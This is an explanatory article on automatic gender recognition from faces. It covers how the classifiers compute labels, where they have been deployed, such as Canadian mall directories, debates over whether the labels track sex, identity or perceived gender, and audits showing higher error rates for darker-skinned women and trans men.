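# Automatic gender recognition from appearance: self-identification, consent and misgendering

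## What automatic gender recognition is and how it works

Automatic gender recognition (AGR) is software that assigns a gender category to a person, nearly always "male" or "female", from their appearance, most often from a photograph or video of the face. In June and July 2018, the property company Cadillac Fairview piloted it in touch-screen maps at twelve Canadian shopping malls, with cameras behind the glass at the edge of the screens, where few visitors would notice them. The software detected a visitor's face, held a picture of it for a few milliseconds, converted the picture into a list of numbers, and estimated an age band and a gender. For one visitor, it estimated a 90% probability of "male". These details come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of the Cadillac Fairview Corporation Limited* (2020), conducted with the commissioners of Alberta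 and British Columbia. The investigation began after someone in Calgary posted a photograph on Reddit of a directory with the words "FaceEncoder" and "FaceAnalyzer" on its screen.

Press reports at the time called this facial recognition, which is a different task. Facial recognition establishes who a person is by comparing one face with another or with a stored collection. Facial analysis estimates attributes such as age or gender without identifying the person. Both start with face detection, which only determines whether a picture contains a face and where. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of such software, makes the same distinction. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) puts identity verification in one programme and the analysis of images in another, and NIST lists its 2015 report on gender classification under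 analysis. Hanaoka's slides on the two programmes, *FATE* (2025), sum up recognition with questions like "same person or not?" and analysis with questions like "how old?".

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) uses "facial analysis" more loosely, as an umbrella term that includes detection and recognition. The same software can also do both analysis and recognition. Cadillac Fairview maintained that its directories had no recognition capability, but the investigators found that they ran FaceNet, a network built to recognise individuals. The directories used FaceNet's numerical representations to tell apart the faces in front of the screen. The commissioners found no evidence that anyone had used these representations to identify shoppers, though a server still held 5,061,324 of them. The distinction between analysis and recognition therefore depends partly on what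 the operator does with the representations.

The face is by far the most common source for AGR. *Gender Recognition Technology* (Scheuerman and Brubaker, 2021) includes systems that work from the voice instead, and others use the way a person walks.

### Sex, gender and appearance

Everyday speech uses "gender" for several things that usually coincide but can differ, as they do for Robin, an invented person. Robin's sex assigned at birth is female, which is what a doctor wrote on the birth record. Robin's legal sex, the sex on official documents, is now male, because as an adult Robin applied for a new passport in a country that offers only F and M, and chose M as the less inaccurate option. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else, and Robin's is neither. Gender expression is the outward signs that others read as gendered, such as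 hair, clothing and make-up. Robin has cropped hair, earrings and a man's suit jacket. Perceived gender is the gender an observer attributes to someone from their appearance. It can differ between observers, so a bus driver might call Robin "sir" and a cashier might say "madam" ten minutes later.

People whose gender identity matches their sex assigned at birth are cisgender (cis). Those whose identity differs from it are transgender (trans), for example a man who was recorded as female at birth. Non-binary people have a gender identity that is not exclusively that of a man or a woman. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness Through Feedback*, point out that the term "non-binary" covers people with more than one gender, people whose gender shifts over time, and people who associate no gender with their experience. They count all non-binary people as trans. Scheuerman and his co-authors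 are more careful, since some non-binary people call themselves trans and others do not.

Quaresmini and Zanotti use "sex" to refer to physical features (chromosomes, hormones, reproductive organs and secondary sexual characteristics). Intersex people have features that do not fit the typical male or female pattern, but their birth records still tend to list them as one or the other. This is one reason to distinguish "sex assigned at birth", which is what someone recorded, from the biology that the record is supposed to summarise.

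A camera in a mall directory captures only Robin's face, hair and collar. Anything the software concludes about Robin's birth record, passport or sense of self comes from that picture.

### From picture to label

Quaresmini and Zanotti divide automatic gender recognition into four steps: detection, pre-processing, feature extraction and classification. Suppose Robin walks up to a screen connected to a system like this.

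The detector scans each video frame for the visual pattern of a face and draws a rectangle, called the bounding box, around any it finds. The software then discards everything outside the box. In the Canadian malls, it also gave each face in view a random number so it could follow two people standing side by side without mixing them up.

Pre-processing reduces differences between the cropped faces that should not affect the classification. The software aligns Robin's face by rotating and scaling it so that the eyes sit where they do in every other picture, evens out brightness and contrast, and shrinks the image. *Vision-based Human Gender Recognition* (2012), a survey from before deep neural networks took over the field, explains that a classifier will pick up brightness or size if those happen to differ between the groups. For example, if the men in the training data were photographed in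 worse light, the classifier will treat a dark picture as evidence of a man. The survey also lists the removal of hair and neck as a pre-processing step. In one study it cites, automatic alignment did not improve gender classification and manual alignment improved it a little. Some developers instead deliberately added misaligned faces to the training data, which seemed to make the classifier more tolerant of misalignment.

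Feature extraction turns the picture into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Older systems used rules chosen by engineers to compute measurements such as distances between facial landmarks or statistics of skin texture. Current systems mostly pass the image through a neural network and use the numbers produced near its end, often several hundred. Training adjusts the network so that faces that differ in ways useful for the task get different vectors, but no single number stands for the jaw or the eyebrows.

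The last step, classification, is a short piece of arithmetic. Call the numbers in the vector x₁, x₂ and so on. The classifier multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and obtains a score z:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

A sigmoid function then squeezes z, which can be any number, into the range between 0 and 1:

p(male) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and p(female) = 1 − p(male)

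To set the weights, a developer collects thousands of face images, each with a ground-truth label, the category the system should treat as correct. A training program then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the labelled category. For a face labelled "male", the penalty is about 0.1 if the classifier gave "male" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The classifier therefore learns to reproduce the labels, whatever the people who assigned them meant by them.

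Robin's vector, cut down to three numbers for legibility, might be (0.8, −1.2, 0.5). With weights of 1.5, 0.6 and −0.4 and a constant of 0.1, the sum is

z = 1.20 − 0.72 − 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.38

and the sigmoid of 0.38 is 0.59. The system gives Robin a 59% probability of being male and 41% of being female. For comparison, the 90% in the Canadian example corresponds to a z of about 2.2.

Many systems compute one score for each label, z_m and z_f, and convert the pair with a function called softmax:

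p(male) = e^(z_m) / (e^(z_m) + e^(z_f))

Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by e^(z_m) gives the sigmoid again, with z equal to z_m − z_f, so the two forms are equivalent when there are two classes.

The last step is to turn 0.59 into a label. The usual rule is to pick the label with the larger probability, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, so the system labels Robin "male". Suppose Robin returns the next day under different lighting and the first number in the vector drops from 0.8 to 0.4. Now z is −0.22, p(male) is 0.45, and the label is "female", although only the picture has changed.

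Commercial tools that classify people as male or female generally return a confidence level with each prediction, as the technology-policy think tank ITIF (2019) noted in a defence of these products. Rekognition, the image-analysis service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, returns "male" or "female" with a confidence figure. The customer who builds an application on Rekognition decides whether anyone looks at the figure.

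The two probabilities always add up to 1, so one of them is always at least 0.5. A system that picks the larger will therefore always give an answer, whether the face is Robin's, a baby's, or one on a poster that the detector mistook for a passer-by. The formula has no value for "neither" or "cannot tell". A developer who wants one has to add it, most simply by raising the confidence threshold, the score above which the system assigns a label. With a threshold of 0.8, the software would not label Robin on either day, because z would have to be above 1.39 or below −1.39.

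Some deployed systems can return "unknown". In 2023 a contractor installed 29 snack machines at the University of Waterloo in Ontario that estimated customers' age and gender without the university's knowledge. The university told the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that the machines logged at least 20% of transactions as "unknown" (*Privacy Complaint PX24-00001*, 2025). When the machines did reach a result, they recorded gender as either "Female" or "Male".

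An "unknown" result of this kind means that the score fell short of the confidence threshold, not that the person belongs to a third gender category. A non-binary person whose features produce a z of 3 is labelled "male" at 95% confidence under any of these thresholds. To predict a third category, a system would need training pictures labelled with that category. A system can also assign no gender at all. In 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service began returning "person" instead of gendered labels, according to the trade publication Biometric Update.

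### Gender from general-purpose models

Since the early 2020s, vision-language models have been able to label gender in pictures without a dedicated classifier. These models process images and text together, and they learn from enormous numbers of captioned pictures. The captions often include gendered words like "man", "her" and "waitress".

One method uses CLIP, a model that maps pictures and sentences to vectors in a shared space. A user writes two sentences, such as "a photo of a man" and "a photo of a woman", and checks which sentence's vector is closer to the picture's. The sentences replace the trained weights used in Robin's case. This is called zero-shot classification, because the user supplies no labelled examples, and *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* (2026) tests it on whole faces and on the region around the eyes. A developer can also train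 a classifier on labelled examples, as before, but use features from a general model that was not designed to recognise gender. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained five simple classifiers, including logistic regression, on features from several such models. With one model's features, all five agreed with the dataset's gender labels more than 99% of the time.

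Users can also ask a chat-style model directly about the gender of people in a photograph. *FaceXBench* (2025), a test of how well such models understand faces, shows a model three photographs and asks which of them depict female individuals. More often, a model mentions gender in a caption without being asked. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) studied this in six models in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*. They searched each caption for gendered words and called the share of captions that contain one the "reveal rate". They also gave the models a picture of, for instance, a doctor along with the beginning of a sentence, and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. Like the classifier, this comparison has only two options, here expressed as pronouns.

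The answer depends on what else is in the prompt, whereas the older systems always give the same picture the same score. In one of Xiang and colleagues' pronoun tests, the error rate of a model called MiniCPM was 27.5 percentage points higher on pictures of women than on pictures of men. When eight example pictures of women were added to the prompt, its error rate was 27.2 points higher on pictures of men.

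The wording of the question matters at least as much. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four openly available models on more than 800 generated images of people at work whose gender was impossible to see, because the figure was faceless or hidden by gear. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models used "the person" in almost every case. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes added a gender, usually male. When asked to guess male or female in one word, all four models labelled every firefighter male. They also labelled the hairdressers male in 88 to 97% of images, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. A general model can therefore leave gender out by default and still assign one when a user or a piece of software requires it, even if the image contains no evidence of the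 person's gender. The models were fairly small and the images were synthetic, so the percentages may not carry over to the largest commercial systems. But a model of any size can serve as a gender classifier if it will answer the question.

### Who uses it, and for what

Audience measurement is the use with the longest public record. The Canadian malls wanted to know who walked past, and the Waterloo snack machines linked an estimated age and gender to each sale. Such products are still on the market. *Cracking the retail conversion code* (2026), a press release from the Johannesburg vendor Solution House Software, advertises camera software that measures the age, gender and mood of people entering a shop, so that the retailer can check whether a window display drew the intended customers. Because the press release is a sales pitch, it is good evidence only that the software is for sale.

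Advertisers have also used the gender label to choose what passers-by get. The World Privacy Forum's *One-Way-Mirror Society* describes a "gender aware" perfume dispenser, launched in Europe in 2009, that estimated the gender of people nearby and chose one of four fragrances accordingly. In 2012 the charity Plan UK put a video poster with a camera at a bus stop on London's Oxford Street for a two-week trial. The poster showed men and women different content as part of a campaign about the lives of some of the world's poorest girls (Netimperative, 2012).

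Access control has more serious consequences for the individual, because the label can determine whether a person gets into a space or service meant for one gender. Scheuerman and colleagues list it among the applications developers have proposed, along with real-time security and robots that adapt to the person in front of them. Quaresmini and Zanotti add identity verification, content recommendation, surveillance and healthcare, where software may use gender to estimate disease risk.

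Researchers and companies also use AGR to count people by gender. AWS recommends its gender predictions mainly for aggregate statistics, such as the percentage of female users on a social media platform. The same tools can label datasets too large to sort by hand. For example, a classifier can assign a gender to each image in a collection of a million photographs to estimate how many women appear in it. If those labels are then used to train or test another system, the classifier's guesses serve as that system's ground truth.

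## What a gender label on a face measures

When a classifier labels a photo of Robin "male", the label could refer to Robin's birth record, Robin's sense of self, or what a stranger would say from the photo. A classifier is valid if it measures what its makers say it measures, but high accuracy doesn't show which of the three it measures, because for most people all three agree. A classifier that tracked only birth records would give the same labels on a test set of cis people as one that tracked identity.

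Two more invented people show where the answers differ. Tom is a cis man with no beard and hair past his shoulders. Leila is a trans woman whom strangers see as a woman. A classifier labels both of them "female".

| Person | Sex assigned at birth | Gender identity | What strangers perceive | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | male | man | man | "female" |
| Leila | male | woman | woman | "female" |
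| Robin | female | neither | varies | "male" or "female", depending on the light |

If the label refers to sex assigned at birth, it is wrong for Tom and Leila. If it refers to gender identity, it is right for Leila, wrong for Tom, and bound to be wrong for Robin. If it refers to how other people perceive the person's gender, it is right for Leila and wrong for Tom, and there is no single right answer for Robin.

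Critics of AGR use cases like these to argue that the software does not report what it claims to. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. A gender classifier presents its output as the person's gender.
2. Its only input is the person's appearance.
3. It learned from ground-truth labels, most of which record other people's judgements of appearance.
4. Appearance does not fix gender identity.
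5. So the classifier reports perceived gender at best.

The second step is true by construction. Robin's case would be enough to support the fourth. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, lead author of *How Computers See Gender*, said more generally in a newspaper interview quoted by The Root that non-binary people "look like any other people", so a system would have nothing to sort them by.

Faces carry a lot of information about gender, and plenty of good measurement is indirect. A thermometer, for example, measures temperature through the expansion of a liquid. But the liquid expands with temperature wherever the thermometer is used, while appearance is an unreliable guide to gender identity for particular, predictable groups of people, and a sharper camera would not change that.

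Some critics go further and argue that software can only assign gender, not recognise it by inference. Keyes (2018) makes this argument in *The Misgendering Machines*, and *Beyond the binary* (2024), a review of 107 papers on speech technology, applies the same distinction to systems that work from the voice. On this view, the software assigns Leila a gender even when it gets hers right. This conclusion also requires the premise that a person's own knowledge of their gender is final. That premise is about authority, not measurement, and the five steps above do not depend on it.

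### Where the labels come from

The third step is an empirical claim about image databases, and Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) looked for evidence of it in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*. They collected 277 research papers on facial analysis from 2014 to 2019, listed every database the papers mentioned, and kept the 92 that held still images of people and had some documentation. Of these, 33 had gender or race labels on individual pictures. All 33 had gender labels, and 15 also had race labels.

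Only four of the 33 databases with gender labels had documentation explaining how the labels were assigned, and only two of those gave a source for the categories. Of the 15 with race labels, six had some explanation. The same documentation often described lighting, image quality and camera angles in great detail. Scheuerman and colleagues suggest that database creators thought gender too obvious to need explaining. The race categories varied widely (one database had only "Caucasian" and "Moroccan"), but nearly all the databases used male and female for gender. One exception, PubFig, had the labels "male" and "attractive woman", with no plain "female".

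The few explanations of how faces were given gender labels describe quite different procedures. For PubFig, three online workers looked at each picture, and a label was kept only if all three agreed. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of politicians from three African and three European countries, based its labels on each politician's name, title (such as "Mr" or "Ms") and appearance in the photograph. The "ground truth" in IBM's Diversity in Faces combined human labellers' judgements with output from an existing gender classifier.

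The evidence for the third step is therefore good but incomplete. Where the documentation didn't explain how gender was labelled, Scheuerman and colleagues assumed that someone had decided by looking at the pictures. That is probably right for most databases, though not for all. One database of Indian film stars took its labels from the film website IMDb, and a politician's title is closer to self-identification than a stranger's judgement of a picture.

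Even with better labels, a classifier would not report identity. If everyone in the training set had stated their own gender, the classifier would learn which looks tend to go with which statements. If it were then shown Tom's face, it would return what people who look like Tom usually say about themselves, which might still be wrong about Tom. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and the third mainly explains why existing systems are further from identity than they need to be.

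### What researchers have meant by "gender"

If developers had always said they were predicting a stranger's guess, the first step would fail and there would be little to argue about. Keyes checked what they did say by searching the full archives of the seven pattern-recognition journals and conferences with the highest h-index, a measure of how often other researchers cite a venue's papers. Keyes included papers that developed AGR and papers that used gender classification only to test a more general method. The search produced 58 papers from 1995 to 2017, all but a handful from the last ten years of that period.

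Keyes then read each paper for three assumptions, stated or unstated: that gender is binary (there are two categories), immutable (nobody's category can change) and physiological (rooted in visible features of the body). Of all the papers, 94.8% treated gender as binary, 72.4% as immutable and 60.3% as physiological. Judging from the percentages, 28 of the papers focused on gender and 30 did not. Among those that did, the shares were 92.9%, 71.4% and 82.1%. Among the others, 40% treated gender as physiological, largely because those papers hardly discussed gender.

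The binary figure is the most reliable, since anyone can check whether a dataset has two labels. It does not show what the researchers believed, because an engineer can use two categories for convenience while knowing that there are more, although almost none of these papers mentioned that anything was missing. The immutability figure required more interpretation. In one of the examples behind it, researchers suspected that a face tagged "female" was "a man in a wig". In another, a paper listed gender alongside age and race as biological traits, which is weak evidence of a view on whether gender can change. Keyes also did the coding alone, so there is no second reader's judgement to compare it with.

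In *From language to algorithm*, Thieme, Saunders and Ferreira (2024) examined 50 papers on face and gender recognition, published between 2010 and 2020 by researchers in 27 countries. Two people read each paper. Seven papers considered trans people, and only one of the seven considered non-binary people. These figures probably overstate how often the field considered either group, because the search terms included "trans", "transgender" and "non-binary".

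Those seven papers almost exclusively used the term "gender transformation", where English speakers say "transition". Several defined being trans by medical treatment, and one stated that a transgender person is someone who undergoes hormone replacement therapy, though many trans people never take hormones. All seven described transition as having a clear start and finish, but some people regard it as lifelong. One paper raised the possibility that someone who was not trans might take hormones to fool a face recognition system at a border. Thieme and colleagues connect this to an old and dangerous stereotype of trans people as deceivers, and call the threat imaginary.

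They also object to papers that looked for facial features that stay the same through transition, reading this as a search for a "true" gender under the surface. That reading seems too strong for the phrases they quote. Some of these papers aimed to match photographs of the same person, and stable features help with that whatever anyone believes about gender.

For the paper that included non-binary people, researchers collected pictures of celebrities and trained a classifier with a third category. Of the celebrities in that category, 36% called themselves non-binary. The rest used words such as "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "agender". By their own account, the new label was therefore wrong for most of the people it was created for.

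Thieme and colleagues also describe how researchers keep using definitions of gender that earlier researchers chose. Researchers compare methods by running them on the same pictures, so a team that wants to show progress has to predict the labels already attached to those pictures. Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of photographs from the web, appeared in 14 of the 50 papers, and 31 of the 48 papers that ran tests used more than one dataset. Every paper in the sample used the word "accuracy" or a related word, which in this setting means agreement with the existing labels.

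### The defence that it detects sex

One reply to the critics is that they misunderstand what the software is meant to detect. *Researchers find facial recognition software recognizes sex, not gender identity*, an article on the conservative US news site The College Fix, makes this reply to *How Computers See Gender*. It argues that the software detects the immutable characteristics that make people male or female, which show in the structure of their faces, and that a system can hardly be faulted for missing an inner condition. This reply fully accepts the fourth step of the argument and disputes only what the output is supposed to be.

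Anatomy gives the defence some support. *Measuring sexual dimorphism in human faces* found that men on average have more sloping foreheads, heavier brow ridges, larger and wider noses, flatter cheeks and more angular jaws. Some of these differences hold across populations. *Population affinity and variation of sexual dimorphism in three-dimensional facial forms* (Tanikawa, Akcam and colleagues, 2021) compared Turkish and Japanese adults and found four sex differences common to both groups, including a shorter lower face in women. *Using the 3D Facial Norms Database to investigate craniofacial sexual dimorphism* found that the average difference exists even in early childhood and grows sharply after puberty.

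*3D Facial Normotypes for Maxillofacial Surgical Planning*, a study of facial measurements for surgeons, used a program to sort 109 people into two groups by face shape alone, with no information about their sex, hair, make-up or clothing. One group contained 63 of the 70 women, and the other contained the remaining seven women and all 39 men. The grouping matched sex for 93.6% of the people.

Yet *Measuring sexual dimorphism in human faces* found that sex accounted for only 3.5% of the total variation in face shape, and 1.7% after removing the differences that come with size. The two results are compatible because a classifier can ignore the many variations unrelated to sex and add up small differences in the brow, nose and jaw. But the sexes overlap a good deal on any single trait, and the surgical study describes its faces as lying along a continuum.

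A classifier could, in principle, estimate sex from bone structure fairly well, but deployed classifiers work from photographs, which also show hair and make-up. Pokorný, Pavlovič and Kleisner (2024), in *Sexual Dimorphism*, list hairstyle with clothing and jewellery as cultural cues. Several groups have tested whether the software uses such cues.

In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues ran IBM's commercial classifier on portraits of politicians. It labelled 92% of dark-skinned women with long hair as female, and 75% of those with short hair. For light-skinned women, the figures were 99.5% and 90%. This does not prove that hair caused the difference, since women with short hair may differ in other ways. The team also trained new classifiers on faces cropped to leave out the hair. The better one did not need hair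 to score well on men and light-skinned women, agreeing with the labels for more than 95% of each group, but it agreed for far fewer dark-skinned women.

A more direct test is to change only the hair. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, generated thousands of artificial faces in matched sets that differed in hair length, skin tone and apparent gender. Two classifiers made more errors on women with shorter hair, but hair length made almost no difference for men. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) edited two photographs and tested them on a classifier trained on FairFace, a widely used dataset. Shortening the hair in one picture turned the label to "male", even with make-up added. Lengthening the hair in the other moved the result towards "female", and removing most of the facial hair changed the label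 to "female".

The findings on make-up conflict. It mattered little in those two photographs, but Muthukumar and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a picture that would get the same label by itself, and for women this was usually the lips, eyes and cheeks, with the lips pink or red. They suspect their classifier learned this from training photographs of celebrities, who wear more make-up than most people. The two experiments tested different things on different classifiers, so both findings may be right. Red lips could be enough for one system to label a face "female" but have little effect on another that can also use long hair.

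For Tom, this evidence is mixed. When Scheuerman, who has long hair, submitted his own picture to the commercial services, half labelled him female, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019). This was only one picture of one man. Most of the artificial men in the matched sets kept their "male" label, but their hair was medium length at most. A long-haired man may well get the right label from most systems. If he does not, a defender can call it an ordinary error of the kind every instrument makes, but it would still count against the claim that the system reads sex from the structure of the face.

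*How Computers See Gender*, as cited by Pennisi (2024) in *Operationalization of (Trans)gender in Facial Recognition Systems*, reports that four commercial services labelled 87.3% of trans women's photographs female, compared with fewer than 2% of men's. If the services detected sex assigned at birth, the two rates should be about equal. The College Fix reports that the software wrongly categorised trans men about 30% of the time. This counts against its own headline, because it means that the software labelled about 70% of them male even though their birth records say "female".

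The photographs came from Instagram, where people choose flattering pictures, and some of the people in them had probably taken hormones or had surgery. One of the seven papers that Thieme and colleagues discuss ran a classifier on patients' photographs before and after facial feminisation surgery. The share labelled female rose from 58.6% to 93.7%, while the patients' birth records and, presumably, their identities stayed the same.

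It is much closer to the truth to say that the software detects a face's current sex-linked traits, including those altered by medicine, along with hair and sometimes lipstick. These are features of appearance, so the label does not reveal something immutable. Building an actual sex detector would also require different labels. Scheuerman and colleagues found that database creators used "sex" and "gender" interchangeably for how a person looks.

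### The defence that it reports perceived gender

The other reply is to accept the validity argument's conclusion and rename the output. Balakrishnan and colleagues, some of whom worked at Amazon Web Services, do this with unusual care, defining "gender" as the algorithm's prediction of what a casual observer would report perceiving. Their test faces were artificial, so the labels could not misstate a real person's identity, just as calling the *Venus de Milo* female describes only how the statue looks to observers.

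Leila's label is correct under this description, and it doesn't describe her past or her sense of self. Some research also requires data on perceived gender. Someone studying whether shop staff are ruder to people they take for women has to know how the staff see the customers, which the customers' own statements would not show.

Software meant to label perceived gender can still disagree with human observers, and it appears to give some cues more weight than they do. In the same experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues used observers' reports as the ground truth, so when the classifiers made more errors on women with short hair, they were disagreeing with people who had looked at the same pictures and seen women. Similarly, a classifier could label Tom a woman when people looking at his picture see a man.

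Perceived gender also depends on the observer. Robin's bus driver and cashier disagree, and so do annotators. Balakrishnan and colleagues collected five judgements per face on a five-step scale from male to female, which let annotators express doubt, but then dropped the faces in the middle of the scale from their analysis. PubFig kept only unanimous labels. Both are sensible ways to get clean data, but they remove people whose perceived gender is uncertain. A customer can therefore learn little about how observers would see Robin from a system built or tested on the remaining data.

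"Gender expression" would be a worse name, because the classifier also responds to brows and jaws, which people don't choose. The name also implies that Tom's long hair expresses his gender, when he may just like it that way.

A more accurate name helps only if people who use the output remember what it means. Balakrishnan and colleagues define what they mean by the term, but they call their definition a mouthful and shorten it to "gender" for the rest of the paper. Keyes also examined 12 human-computer interaction papers, published between 2014 and 2017, that used AGR as a tool, mostly to study people on social media. None described how the software modelled gender, and none mentioned that model among its limitations. One presented an average confidence of about 95% as a sign of reliability, but a confidence score does not measure whether the person would agree with the label.

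Twelve academic papers are a small sample, and they cannot show how shop managers or advertisers read a dashboard. But researchers have good reason to care what their variables mean, and one team compared the software's labels with the words people used in their Twitter profiles. The software labelled as female 82% of the 2,433 users who described themselves with a word like "wife" or "mom", and as male 86% of the 2,033 who used a word like "husband" or "dude". Some of the mismatches may come from profile pictures of somebody else. The team reported the comparison as a test of how accurately the software inferred gender, and went on using the labels as the users' gender.

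## How often the systems are wrong, and for whom

Published accuracy figures for gender classifiers are high. Researchers often test the classifiers on Adience, a collection of smartphone photographs from Flickr with each person labelled "male" or "female". *Benchmarking CLIP for Zero-Shot Face and Periocular Gender Estimation* lists ten earlier systems, the best of which agreed with those labels on 97.6% of faces. CLIP agreed on 95.5% without any training for the task.

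Accuracy can be lower on the pictures that researchers use in their own studies. *Methods and Annotated Data Sets Used to Predict the Gender and Age*, a review of research on Twitter users, found ten studies that relied on off-the-shelf software, most often Face++, from the Chinese company Megvii. Two teams compared Face++'s gender labels with their own and found agreement of 88% and 94.4%. Four of the ten studies included no check.

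These numbers are averages over everyone in the test, so they don't show whether the systems are wrong more often for some groups than for others. Two audits of commercial services, published in 2018 and 2019, broke the average down by group.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in April and May 2017. The test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained 1,270 official portraits of politicians from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. The paper calls types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". The table shows each service's error rate for each group.

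| Group | Share of faces | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's system made no errors on lighter-skinned men, while IBM's misclassified more than a third of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but accounted for between 61% and 72% of each service's errors.

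The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which had good resolution, consistent lighting and a wide range of skin types. All of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women. That makes picture quality an unlikely explanation, but it does not prove that skin tone itself causes the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may be associated with face shapes, or ways of presenting gender, that were rare in the training pictures.

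The audit did not measure error rates for trans people. Its labels, "male" and "female", recorded whether the labellers perceived each politician as a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru called this view of gender reductionist but used it because the services did. They also noted that no company documented whether its product was supposed to classify gender identity or biological sex.

Their figures also show how much an overall score depends on who is in the test. They found that only 7.4% of the people in Adience were darker-skinned women. If IBM's service had kept the same error rate for each group on a test with Adience's mix of people, its overall accuracy would have been about 93% instead of 88%.

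According to Gebru (2019), in *Race and Gender*, Microsoft and IBM responded with new versions within six months. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's services on the same parliamentary portraits, along with a classifier trained for the study. That classifier came closer to the 2018 pattern of errors than the commercial services did. This is consistent with companies having fixed a well-publicised failure, though a good score on a famous test set is weak evidence of accuracy on other faces.

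*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested five commercial and open-source systems on a new collection of faces and found that the gap persisted. All five were less accurate for women from the Global South than for women from the Global North, and less accurate for women than for men within each region.

### The 2019 audit

Scheuerman and colleagues studied how such services handle people who are trans or non-binary, which could not be determined from Gender Shades. They first examined the documentation of ten commercial services and tested the services on stock photographs. Eight classified gender, all using exactly two categories. Clarifai, a small American company, called its feature "gender appearance" and returned "masculine" or "feminine". The others used "male" and "female" or their initials. Three of the eight, including Microsoft's, returned a label with no confidence score,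 so customers could not set a stricter threshold.

They then tested five services: Amazon, Clarifai, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They left out Face++ because it reserved the right to reuse submitted photographs for its own research. Google had no gender classifier, so the accuracy figures cover only the other four.

To find test pictures, the researchers asked seven queer, trans or non-binary acquaintances what words people use for their own gender, and chose seven that were common as Instagram hashtags. They collected public posts with each hashtag from Instagram's "recent" feed, because its "top" feed favours celebrities. They kept clear, unfiltered pictures of one person with at least three quarters of the face visible, until they had 350 for each hashtag, or 2,450 in all. For the four hashtags that fit a two-label system, they counted "female" as correct for #woman and #transwoman, and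 "male" as correct for #man and #transman. The table shows the percentage that each service got right.

| Service | #woman | #man | #transwoman | #transman | #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 99.4 | 95.4 | 90.6 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Clarifai | 95.1 | 98.3 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 0 |
| IBM | 98.6 | 97.4 | 94.3 | 71.4 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 100.0 | 99.4 | 87.1 | 72.8 | 0 |
| Average | 98.3 | 97.6 | 87.3 | 70.5 | 0 |

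The services were wrong about 2% of the time for #woman and #man, and about 30% of the time for trans men. Amazon labelled 134 of the 350 trans men female. The zeros in the last column were deduced from the two-label format rather than measured. One genderqueer user had written in capitals that nobody should call them "she" or "her", and every service that classified gender labelled them female.

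With 350 pictures in a group, chance could move a service's score for trans men by about five percentage points either way. The 27-point gap between #man and #transman is far too big to be due to chance, but the difference between IBM and Microsoft on trans men could be. The published table also has a flaw because Microsoft's perfect score on #woman is based on 100 pictures, while the other services' scores are based on 350. Errors on the missing 250 pictures would not change the results for trans people.

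Across all four services and both trans groups, the error rate was 21%. CU Boulder's press release, *Facial recognition software has a gender problem*, overstates the error rate in its opening, which claims that such systems get transgender people wrong more than a third of the time. Only Amazon's error rate for trans men was that high.

The services misgendered trans men much more often than trans women. Scheuerman and colleagues suspect that the services learned to recognise a narrower range of male faces than female ones because the men in the training pictures varied less. This is a guess, since they had no access to the training data. The cut-off each company set between the two labels could also explain part of the difference. Amazon's service favoured the "female" label, which made it more accurate for women, cis and trans, and less accurate for men. Clarifai's did not, and it was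 about equally inaccurate for trans women and trans men.

Moving a system's threshold can greatly change how accurate it is for each gender. *Benchmarking CLIP* also tested CLIP on pictures of the eye region alone, where its best version was right for 98.8% of men and only 54.9% of women. Moving the threshold changed those figures to 82.5% of men and 87.6% of women. A company could probably misgender fewer trans men by adjusting its service in the same way, but the service would then label more trans women male.

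### How far the 2019 figures can be trusted

The hashtags are better evidence of identity than a stranger's guess, but they are imprecise. Many posts had several hashtags. Some of the men under #man may be trans, and some of the people under #transman may be non-binary, as Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge. The university's press release calls the #man and #woman groups "cisgender", which is an assumption, though presumably true of most people in them. If some of the men under #man were trans, the real gap between cis and trans men is probably a little wider than the table shows.

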